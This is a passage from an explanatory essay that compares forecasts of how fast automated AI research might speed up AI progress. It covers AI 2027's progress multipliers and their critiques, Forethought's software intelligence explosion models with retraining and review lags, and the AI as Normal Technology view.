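The simulation then averages this with the pace of computing growth, because the forecasters attribute about half of AI progress to computing power.

The pseudonymous critic titotal attacked this formula, among many other parts of the model, in June 2025. The formula gives a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022 when run backwards from 2025. That implies a much larger speedup in research since 2022 than Jurkovic's own estimate, which is that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thank titotal for pointing out a few mistakes, but reject most of the criticisms and deny that the problems add up to a bad model.

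On this formula the criticism was sound. In a note of December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic explain that they had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1:

m = 1 + (m₀ − 1) · ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^f

The corrected version never falls below 1, however far back in time it is run. With m₀ at 1.1 and m₁ at 8.5, it gives a speedup of 1.87 at the halfway point, compared with 3.06 in the faulty code. The mistake made the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder about nine months too early.

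Both versions tie the multiplier to the AI's current abilities, so each gain in ability speeds up research immediately. According to titotal, removing these speedups moves Lifland's original median on the RE-Bench route about four years later. Slow adoption before the milestone could therefore delay that median by at most about four years, which is the delay if the company didn't use AI in research at all until the superhuman coder arrived.

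Lifland's original median was August 2027 by the time-horizon route and December 2028 by the RE-Bench route. In May 2025 Lifland revised these to February 2029 and March 2030 respectively, mainly to account better for diminishing returns to research. The original forecasts that also weighed factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, had medians of 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

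The story's date of March 2027 is earlier than all of these. One of the story's authors explains in *Comments on AI 2027* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the project began. That median later moved to early 2028, but the team kept the date because every author still thought 2027 was roughly the most likely year.

### From the coder to superintelligence

The takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stays fixed after that. Two of its milestones lie beyond the superhuman AI researcher. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the company's median researcher, on a logarithmic scale of skill. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead in every cognitive task, measured against whole professions.

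For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimate how long people would need to cross it without AI help or more chips, and then how much AI would speed that up.

| Milestone | Human-only time to the next | Progress multiplier | Median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
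| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | – | 2,000 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The forecasters reached the four-year estimate by considering several cases. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or nearly one, in which case the gap would take no time to close. If the missing skills only need new training environments, people might build them in two years. If those environments also need much more computing power, or if closing the gap requires new science, the forecasters guess about five years.

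The 19-year estimate assumes diminishing returns, with each doubling of all the research ever done bringing the same improvement. Suppose the field has put in ten years of research by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, and needs five more to match the best. Total research has then grown by a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so total research must grow by a factor of 1.5², from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years. The 95-year estimate comes from the same reasoning, with a median of one and a half further jumps. The 80% range for this last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

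Those figures imply high returns to research. The forecasters calculate that doubling total research effort doubles the AI's value as a researcher about four times. They put Davidson's comparable figure at two in 2022 and 1.2 in later work. They attribute the difference to Davidson mostly measuring the reduction in resources needed to match an old AI, which understates the value of abilities that older methods could not have reached with any amount of resources.

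To get dates, they let the multiplier grow exponentially as the company crosses each gap. If the gap needs H years of human-only research and the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂, the time it takes is

T = H · (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the four-year gap this gives 0.40 years, or about 0.34 after allowing for the 15% chance that there is no gap. It gives 0.30 years for the 19-year gap and 0.16 for the 95-year gap. These match the published medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. The medians add up to less than ten months, but the median for the whole takeoff is 13 months. It is higher than their sum because each estimate has a long tail of slow outcomes.

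Under the formula, the first gap, from the coder to the researcher, takes longer than either of the others, although it needs by far the least research. More than two thirds of that time goes on the first half of the work, when the multiplier is still between 5 and 11. The length of this takeoff therefore depends heavily on how fast research goes in the first few months after the coder arrives, when the company has had the least time to get used to it.

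### How 100 times faster coding becomes 5 times faster research

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster, based on the speed, number and skill of its copies. They then estimate five effects on research.

| Effect | What the company does differently | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | Gives all its chips to the most important project for a while | 1.5 to 3 |
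| Smaller experiments | Looks for cheaper versions of its experiments and favours research that needs little computing power | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste | Has AI check experiments for bugs, watch them run and stop them early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments | Tests more variables at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity | Relies on copies that share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The geometric midpoints are 2.12, 1.55, 1.55, 1.28 and 0.89, and their product is 5.8. The forecasters give a 90% range of 3.4 to 10 and settle on 5, which they call a guess. A superhuman coder would also help a little with choosing experiments, which suggests a higher number, but the same method gives an implausibly high result for the superhuman researcher, which suggests a lower one.

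The largest factor in the speedup comes from concentrating chips on the most important team. Today, increasing that team's share of the company's computing power from 20% to 100% would make it only about 1.5 times faster. Once coding takes almost no time, the same change might make it five times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the company reorganises, so they don't need coding to fill 81% of research time, as Amdahl's law would require. If the company instead installs the coder but keeps dividing its chips and sizing its experiments as before, the first two factors drop out and the other three multiply to about 1.8. That is close to the 1.66 that Amdahl's law gives when coding takes up 40% of research time.

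So most of the fivefold speedup depends on people changing what they do. Managers have to concentrate the computing power, and every team has to rethink which experiments are worth running. Even reducing waste requires people to trust the AI enough to let it stop an expensive run while they sleep. A determined company could make these changes quickly, but the forecast includes no time for them. A company halfway through the change might have a multiplier of 2 or 3 with the same AI.

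### The evidence for 25 and above

For the superhuman AI researcher milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland try the same kind of breakdown and get a speedup of 417x. This feels too high to them, so they turn to surveys.

One calculation in AI 2027 assumes that everyone at the company works 30 times faster with the same chips, so each person has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of the computing power. AI 2027 lowers this to 40% for leading companies, whose research needs more computing power, and extrapolates to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% gives a speedup of about 7. (The extrapolation formula it provides gives 26%, which would make the speedup nearly 8.) The calculation then multiplies by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, and by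 2.5 for every worker being as good as the best. It takes off about half for the lack of diversity, which leaves a speedup of 26.

The 2.5 comes from the answers of eight friends of the forecasters with experience at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The forecasters asked them how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best person instead of its median one, and the median answer was 6.25. The forecasters take the square root because a real company already has some of its best people.

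The other calculation starts from a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague, working 30 times as fast, and their answers averaged about a fivefold speedup of AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because they are interested only in the software half of progress. They then multiply by 2.5 again, which gives 24 after rounding in the simulation, and settle on 25.

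The estimates of 26 and 24 both depend on the same 2.5 from the same eight people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. When the five employees interviewed estimated the speedup from each cause separately, their answers multiplied to about 14, nearly three times what they said when asked for the total. People seem to overestimate when they multiply factors. When this method gave Kokotajlo and Lifland 417, they had surveys to use instead. They had only the factors for the superhuman coder, so the same problem may also affect its multiplier, which matters most for the first months of takeoff.

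The forecasters extrapolate the higher multipliers from differences between human researchers. The eight friends thought that better research taste alone would make a company of its best researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, so the forecasters multiply 25 by 3.25², or roughly 10, to get 250. For artificial superintelligence they multiply by another 8.

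### What has to happen in no time

All these multipliers describe a company that has already adapted. The estimate for the coder starts with a coder already integrated into the company's research. The survey question is about copies of colleagues, who would already know the codebase and whom to ask. In the appendix that defines the multiplier, any new researchers in the comparison get time "to adapt to the company and AIs". This is a sensible definition, but the simulation applies the multiplier from the day the milestone arrives, as if the company had already adapted.

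AI 2027 also assumes that research results can be put to use quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because companies can apply improved algorithms "almost immediately" to train better AIs, whereas new chips take a long time to manufacture. In the story, after the superhuman coder, OpenBrain generally keeps training its existing models rather than retraining from scratch, sometimes after distillation (training a new model on an old one's outputs). The forecasters also cite an argument that retraining is unlikely to decide whether a software intelligence explosion happens. Even if that is right, a few weeks of training would matter to the dates, because the whole step from coder to researcher takes only four months.

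Their list of what they had no time to model includes uncertainty about the multipliers and growth in computing power. Adoption isn't on it.

The best argument for leaving out the delay is probably that a superhuman coder could do much of the work of its own adoption. It could connect itself to the codebase, write tests to check its output and build tools for the researchers, all much faster than engineers can today. It would help less with deciding which team gets the chips. Under the definition, people still set the research direction, and Kokotajlo and Lifland picture elite human scientists managing large teams of AI agents.

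### Slower forecasts from FutureSearch

Much of the disagreement over when the superhuman coder will arrive comes from the gaps, and FutureSearch estimates the widest ones. It later described its forecast as about three times as long as the other forecasters'. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz gives only practical reasons for the extra time.

FutureSearch differs most from the other forecasters on work without ready-made feedback, for which it allows about 14 months more. Developers train today's systems with ratings from people, from models that imitate people, or from automatic tests. Schwarz finds it hard to see how a company could build an AI for six-month tasks in much less than six months if people need about that long to produce training examples or check the result. FutureSearch adds eight months for large codebases because it thinks a change of 20,000 lines differs in kind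 from a small one and may need new training data. It adds seven months for cost because it expects the price of running a model at a given level of performance to fall tenfold a year, while the others start from a roughly fiftyfold fall.

These are delays in building the AI, so they come before the milestone. The remaining ten months are for unforeseen difficulties, some of them organisational. Even on a well-defined project such as speeding up one piece of code, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part, and how to put the parts together. FutureSearch counts this coordination as something the AI must learn. If a company used the agents before they had learned it, its own staff would have to coordinate them, and the same ten months would count as slow adoption.

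FutureSearch's three forecasters think people alone would need 11.5 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one, well below Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19 years. Yet they expect the step to take a year with AI's help, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expect 0.3 years. With multipliers rising from 25 to 250, 11.5 years of research would take only about two months. Either FutureSearch expects much smaller multipliers, or it expects delays that AI can't shorten. Its median forecasts fit both explanations.

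### The bet against Amdahl's law

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, published within weeks of the scenario, Steve Newman argues that developing AI involves much more than designing and running experiments. People also clean data, devise evaluations, look after training runs and test for safety, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. Suppose there are 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI gives no help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so however good AI is at the other 190, research can go at most 100 times faster, far below a multiplier of 2,000.

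Greenblatt replied that the milestones already rule this out. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher has to beat human researchers at whatever would otherwise hold research back. It also runs 30 times faster than people, so even if it is no better than a person at Newman's ten activities, it finishes them in a thirtieth of the time, and the ceiling rises from 100 to 3,000. One of the scenario's authors agreed and wrote that the analysis "stands firm".

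In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdraws the objection for AIs that meet these definitions, but still finds the very large multipliers hard to believe. Newman adds that milestones this broad may take longer to reach, since a superhuman AI researcher now has to be good at nearly everything. Greenblatt thinks the multipliers are too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, and that together these make a somewhat slower takeoff likely and a much slower one quite possible.

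Greenblatt's reply works best for the later milestones. A superhuman coder has to beat people only at engineering, so the rest of research can still limit the speedup. Greenblatt grants this but doesn't expect it to change the result much. The coder's multiplier of 5 is small enough that Newman's ten activities that are hard to speed up would hardly affect it. But the multiplier depends on the reorganisation, and defining what the AI can do doesn't guarantee that the reorganisation happens.

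In the discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman said that projects usually take longer than planned and that the forecasters might have missed some sources of delay. As an example, Newman suggested a delay between the existence of AI models that surpass people at all the work of developing AI and the time when a company has "fully adopted" them, but immediately conceded that this delay might not matter inside a leading laboratory. The scenario's author agreed that forecasts made in this way probably share the optimism of most plans, but nobody in the exchange estimated how long adoption would take.

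## Forethought's models of a software intelligence explosion

*AI 2027* needs a separate guess for the speed of research at each milestone. The research organisation Forethought starts from a single milestone, AI that can do all AI research, and makes one estimate of how much faster research goes at that point. It then calculates whether progress will keep accelerating or slow down. Eth and Davidson work out the condition for continued acceleration in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and Davidson and Houlden build a simulation on it in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Both Forethought papers hold computing hardware fixed, so any acceleration has to come from software.

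### When progress accelerates

Eth and Davidson begin with a toy example. A company has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI's software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. The next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and an infinite number of doublings fit into eight months.

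The parameter r summarises this. It is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and twice the workforce is available to do it, so

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes 30 days and r = 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and software becomes infinitely good in under three months. If r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, so research can go very fast for a while without an explosion. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* covers that case, assuming that computing power keeps growing after automation.

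Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For computer vision, Epoch AI estimates 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raises this to between 1 and 4, because the estimate leaves out improvements made after training and new abilities that are worth more than efficiency. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, and that power would not grow in a software-only explosion. Eth and Davidson give a 30% to 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

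These adjustments are rough, and so are the underlying data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that the estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are so uncertain that the true values could be above or below 1. One problem is that counting a field's papers misses ideas that came from other fields.

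### The starting speedup

An AI that can do all research could be barely better than the staff it replaces or vastly better, so Davidson and Houlden have to specify where their simulation starts. They assume that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times faster, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Much of the explosion would already be over if they used a stronger definition. With a weaker one, the explosion would start slowly, and the model would omit the growth in computing power that would speed it up in reality.

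They then estimate the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software progress would be than in recent years.

| Method | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers estimate the total | 10 |
| The same five estimate each cause separately | 28 |
| *AI 2027*'s calculation from researchers' slowdown with less computing power | 21 |
| *AI 2027*'s list of effects, for a superhuman coder | 5 |
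| A formula from economics | 15 |

In the formula, thinking 30 times faster multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because experiments also need computing power. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Only this last method is independent of *AI 2027*, which also used the interviews behind the first two rows. Davidson and Houlden estimate a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32. Their median is lower than most of the estimates, partly because they expect weaker AIs to have already found many of the easier improvements.

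The lag between AI capability and faster research comes before the simulation, which begins once the company has deployed the AI and, in Forethought's words, "this boost is first felt". If deployment took a year, every date would be later, but the simulation would otherwise run the same way and produce the same headline results, because those measure how much progress happens in the fastest year, whenever that year comes.

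### What the simulation finds

Two further assumptions make the simulation less explosive than the toy example. The first is that doubling the AI labour does not double the pace of progress. It raises it by a factor of 2^p, where p has a median of 0.3, so the rule becomes

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

With r = 3, each doubling now takes 87% as long as the last, compared with 63% before. The second assumption is a ceiling on how good software can get, which Davidson and Houlden put at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated researcher. They base this on estimates of how far AI is from learning as efficiently as a person and how much better than the brain a learning algorithm could be, and they admit to a fair amount of guesswork. Every doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling.

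The median starting value of r is 1.2, so in a typical run r falls to 1 when software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. Progress accelerates slightly at first and then slows for the rest of the way.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different inputs. They assume that software has recently supplied half of AI progress and computing power the other half, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

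| Progress at the recent rate | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The feedback loop has surprisingly little effect on the one-year figures. If progress stayed at its starting speed all year, three years of progress in one would require a starting speedup of at least 6, and ten years would require at least 20. Davidson and Houlden's distribution gives those speedups probabilities of 60% and 17%, almost the same as the simulated figures. Over a year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. The loop matters more for the four-month figures, which would be 21% and zero at a constant speed. The one-year figures therefore depend almost entirely on the starting speedup, which the forecasters chose by judgment and which a company would get only after fully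 adopting the AI.

Forethought gives about a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than *AI 2027*'s median.

### What the gradual boost stands for

In the main simulation, research reaches its new speed immediately. In a variant called the gradual boost, software progress starts 10% faster than usual, and the speedup rises to its full value over five years.

The gradual rise in the speedup in this variant represents partial automation by weaker AIs before one can do everything. The speedup rises because computing power grows about 4,000-fold over the five years and produces better AIs. Each AI speeds up research as soon as it exists, so the variant includes no more rollout time than the main simulation.

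The results make sense only if the variant represents an earlier start rather than a slower rollout. Because more of the easy improvements are still available at that earlier point, Davidson and Houlden raise the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and move the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of ten years' progress in one year then rises from 17% to 32%, while the chance of three years' progress hardly changes. But a company that is slow to use its AI doesn't gain extra easy improvements. A model of slow rollout would keep the gradual rise in speed and leave r and the ceiling at their original values. That could only lower the chances, since the company would use up some of the easy improvements before reaching full speed.

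### The retraining lag

Forethought explicitly models the delay caused by retraining. Training one of the best models takes about three months, and if every generation took that long to train, software's doubling time could not keep shrinking.

Training can get faster, though, because a company can use an algorithm that is twice as efficient to train a smarter model in the same time or an equally smart one in half the time. In Forethought's note on retraining, Davidson treats progress as two steps, improving the software and then retraining, and asks what it takes to do both twice as fast. On a rough central estimate, software must double five times before the pace of software research doubles, and a sixth doubling is used to halve the training time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes six doublings of software, about 20% more than if no retraining were needed.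 In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, two are needed, so retraining slows the fastest explosions most.

The argument assumes that training is easy to spread across many chips at once. If it isn't, retraining could slow progress much more. The argument also assumes that the company stops improving its software during training, which real companies don't do, so it may overstate the slowdown.

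Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gives much longer delays. It starts with a fully automated researcher that took 100 days to train. Half the computing power then goes into research and half into continuously training the AI further. In the version without retraining, all the computing power goes into research and improvements take effect at once. The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good.

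| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run of 100 days | First training run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days and about twice as long if it takes 30. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have become much shorter by then or there are large improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools and more efficient ways of running a model.

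The 20% and threefold figures differ because of how gradually AI takes over research. If the change is gradual, companies will already have shortened their training runs by the time research is fully automated, so little delay remains. If full automation comes suddenly, the first training runs after it will still be as long as today's.

The later simulation uses the milder version. Davidson and Houlden add one doubling to the number needed, which raises their estimated chance of three years' progress in one year from 56% to 57%. The chance of ten years' progress also rises, from 17% to 19%, probably because a company can lengthen its training runs again once progress slows. But their main simulation begins with a sudden jump in speed, and the retraining note expects the longer delay in that case. At the median speedup of 8, software doubles every 11 days, so a 100-day training run would last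 almost nine doublings. Davidson and Houlden say their starting speedup already allows for training time, although none of the methods behind it estimates that time separately.

### A lag that AI cannot shorten

All of this relies on training runs getting shorter without limit. Forethought shows why in a footnote. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. But if people need a month to review each new model before it may do research, the total time has no limit, because 100 models need 100 months of review.

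Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AIs have done, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk. Yet Eth and Davidson recommend something close to such a pause. They want companies to commit not to exceed a certain pace of progress, for example five times the recent one, without precautions that include approval by outsiders for high-stakes decisions. Davidson and Houlden's median starting speedup is 8, which is already above that example limit.

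How much a fixed review delays progress depends on what the company does during it. The table returns to the toy example, in which doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and adds a one-month review before each improved AI can start work. It compares a company whose approved AIs continue research during the review with one that stops research.

| Time until the improved AIs are in use | No review | Research continues | Research stops |
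|---|---|---|---|
| First ten doublings | 7.5 months | 12.5 months | 17.5 months |
| Next ten doublings | 13 days | 2.9 months | 10.4 months |

If research stops, doublings cannot come faster than once a month, so acceleration gives way to steady exponential growth. Eth and Davidson mention this as something people might choose deliberately. Growth would still be about 4,000-fold a year at that rate.

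If research continues, progress keeps accelerating, but software never becomes infinitely good in a finite time. When the company reaches its twentieth doubling of software efficiency, the reviewers have approved only 15, so they have five new versions to examine at once, the newest 32 times as efficient as any version they have approved. Reviewing such a system would probably take longer than reviewing the first one, which would slow progress further.

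Fixing r at 1, close to its median, makes the lag's effect on the simulation easiest to see, because progress without a lag then neither accelerates nor slows. Each doubling by which the AIs doing the research lag behind the newest software cuts the pace by about a fifth. Without a lag, the average speedup over the first year is 8, and the year brings four years of overall progress. A one-month lag reduces the speedup to 5.5 and the overall progress to 2.8 years. A three-month lag reduces them to 3.9 and two years, and a six-month lag to 3.1 and about one and a half years.

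The claim that software progress would be several times faster than today still holds with a lag of a few months, but the median case no longer fits three years of progress into one. The lag reduces the most dramatic outcomes more, because software that improves faster gets further ahead during the same month. Even the highest starting speedup, 32, falls to about 13 with a one-month review, which gives less than seven years of progress in a year. Fitting ten years into one would then require r to stay well above 1 for much of the year.

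## AI as Normal Technology: forecasts that expect delays of years

A lag of a few months noticeably changes Forethought's results, but other forecasters expect AI's effects to trail its capabilities by decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. They expect the same of AI even if its capabilities keep improving fast.

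"AI as Normal Technology" forecasts delays of years across the whole economy. This forecast matters for takeoff only if the same delays occur inside an AI company that uses its own models for research.

### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from a new technology to its effects into stages. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, and it may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan calls the last stage "adaptation".

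| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Hardware, cost, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Unreliability, unwritten knowledge, and the need to learn from real use |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | The time people take to learn a tool and change their habits |
| Diffusion | Factories rebuilt around electric power | The time organisations and institutions take to change |

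*AI as Normal Technology* explains the limit on applications by comparing two technologies that improve through practice. The program AlphaZero surpassed people at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by driving more, but their development has taken over two decades because safety limits how quickly companies can expand their trials. In Cotra and Narayanan's debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra attributes this kind of delay to developers having to wait for the data and to people who may not want to be test subjects while the system still has bugs.

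The essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and the gain in labour productivity was under one percentage point. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

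"AI as Normal Technology" takes its main historical evidence on diffusion from Paul David's study of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners had reason to hesitate, because electrifying a factory did not by itself make it much more efficient. The large gains came once owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because these arrangements had to be discovered through experiments across many industries.

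This part of the history also applies to AI companies. In *AI 2027*, most of the speedup from a superhuman coder depends on the company reorganising its research. A laboratory that installs the coder but keeps its old habits would miss most of that speedup, much like a factory that installed electric motors but kept its old floor plan.

The length of electrification's delay carries over less well to AI research, because a laboratory can reassign its chips in a day, while factory owners had to alter their buildings. Kapoor and Narayanan give only the 40-year total for electrification, not the time each stage took. They say that more empirical work on the lag between innovation and diffusion would help.

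### What they say about automated AI research

Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of decades applies to change in the economy, not to AI research. They say their argument would hold even if progress in methods "can be arbitrarily sped up", because they think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use. On this view, the economy would still take decades to change even if a software intelligence explosion began inside a company next year.

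"AI as Normal Technology" discusses the speed of research separately, and the limits it describes are mostly bottlenecks rather than lags. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but the paper expresses doubt that ideas advance at the same rate. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades because other approaches were in fashion. A study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. If the same is true of AI research, a laboratory could multiply its research output without making much more progress.

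"AI as Normal Technology" leaves open the possibility that self-improvement could speed up the development of AI methods without limit, but considers a gradual increase in automation more likely because AI development already relies heavily on AI. Gradual automation can still be fast. In Davidson's simulations, AI also takes over research task by task, yet the median takeoff lasts about three years.

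In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor are more definite. They think the field is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its own design, and that there are more research problems to solve first than they had realised. Even if AI achieved it, they do not expect superintelligence to follow, because many limits on building and using powerful AI are outside the system, so improving its design would not remove them. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

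*AI as Normal Technology* claims that AI's economic effects will take decades and, separately, that AI is far from able to take over the research in AI laboratories. Neither claim is an estimate of the delay between AI capability and faster AI research, so a forecaster who used "decades" for that delay would be relying on a claim the paper never makes.

### Whether the limits apply inside an AI company

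The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a long reply from the AI 2027 team, rejects both the claim that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse and the claim that AI progress has strict speed limits. The case against long delays is stronger inside a laboratory than in the wider economy, because the developer is also the user. The people who build a model know its weaknesses, can write their own tools for it and can start using it before the public does. They don't have to sell it to anyone, and, as Davidson argues, they face few regulations.

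Unwritten knowledge is also a smaller problem for AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to learn much of what it needs separately in each organisation, partly because firms don't want to share sensitive data with AI companies. An AI company already has its own code, experiment records and internal discussions, and can train on them. AI may also help companies adopt it, whereas electric motors could not help redesign factories.

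AI companies do seem to be moving quickly. The workshop report *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as an increasingly integral part of the research pipeline at leading companies. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicts that within a year or two, each leading lab's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AIs.

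A count of AI workers doesn't measure how much useful work they do, though. In the guide, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish deployment from diffusion, which depends on how many people use a tool, for how long and for what. The same distinction applies in a laboratory, where all the engineers may have a new model on its first day but spend months finding out which work they can safely hand over to it.

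Hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would also need managing. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide research among many workers as a technology that itself has to improve. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AIs on one project, are an example. In the past this technology usually kept up because research workforces grew fairly slowly. If automation multiplies the workforce within a year, the technology may fall behind, leaving the company with far more researchers than it knows how to use. An AI laboratory could then have to reorganise before it benefits fully, as factories did with electricity, although AIs could run the organisational experiments much faster than factory owners did.

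The need for feedback from the real world may also cause delay. The Second Thoughts blog post *Lab vs. Life* traces much of the disagreement to this need, since *AI 2027* describes progress inside a laboratory, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect progress at the pace of real deployments. In this respect, AI research looks more like chess than driving, because a company can try a new training method on a small model, see within hours or days whether it works, and endanger nobody if it fails. Feedback on which questions deserve research is slower, because it may take months to learn whether a result is useful.

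Fast feedback on AI research may not produce an AI that is good at everything else. A company could automate its own research within months and still need years of trials before its AI could run a hospital ward. Kapoor and Narayanan could then be right that AI will change the economy slowly, even if *AI 2027* is right that AI research will speed up quickly, at least until that research produced an AI that learned new jobs as easily as people do. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also takes a middle position, arguing that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

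### The joint statement of November 2025

The two camps have tried to find out where they disagree. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan et al., 2025) lists 11 points of agreement. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who all worked on *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the joint paper's first draft.

The agreement depends on the meaning of "strong AGI", which is AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI arrives, all five expect AI to be a normal technology. They think that when AI automates part of AI research, something else will hold the process back, so research will accelerate, but "not dramatically so". It is surprising that Kokotajlo and Lifland signed this, because they gave a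 superhuman coder a multiplier of 5, but a footnote says they expect AI to stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

In the Asterisk statement, all five agree that industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust AI and build the interfaces and workflows it needs. They do not say how long this takes in an AI company. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within a decade. By definition, it would be better than people at moving to new tasks, so a laboratory would no longer have to wait for staff to retrain when AI takes over their jobs.

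Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI, two to four years later than their medians when *AI 2027* came out. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. All five think AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but the *AI 2027* team regards RE-Bench as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research, while Kapoor and Narayanan think even a perfect score is weak evidence of how well AI would do real work.

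Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the AI 2027 team mainly about whether strong AGI can be built in a laboratory alone. Kapoor and Narayanan think it can't, because it needs a feedback loop with the world, which limits the pace of progress. The AI 2027 team expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Neither side argues that a laboratory would leave an AI capable of doing research unused for years.

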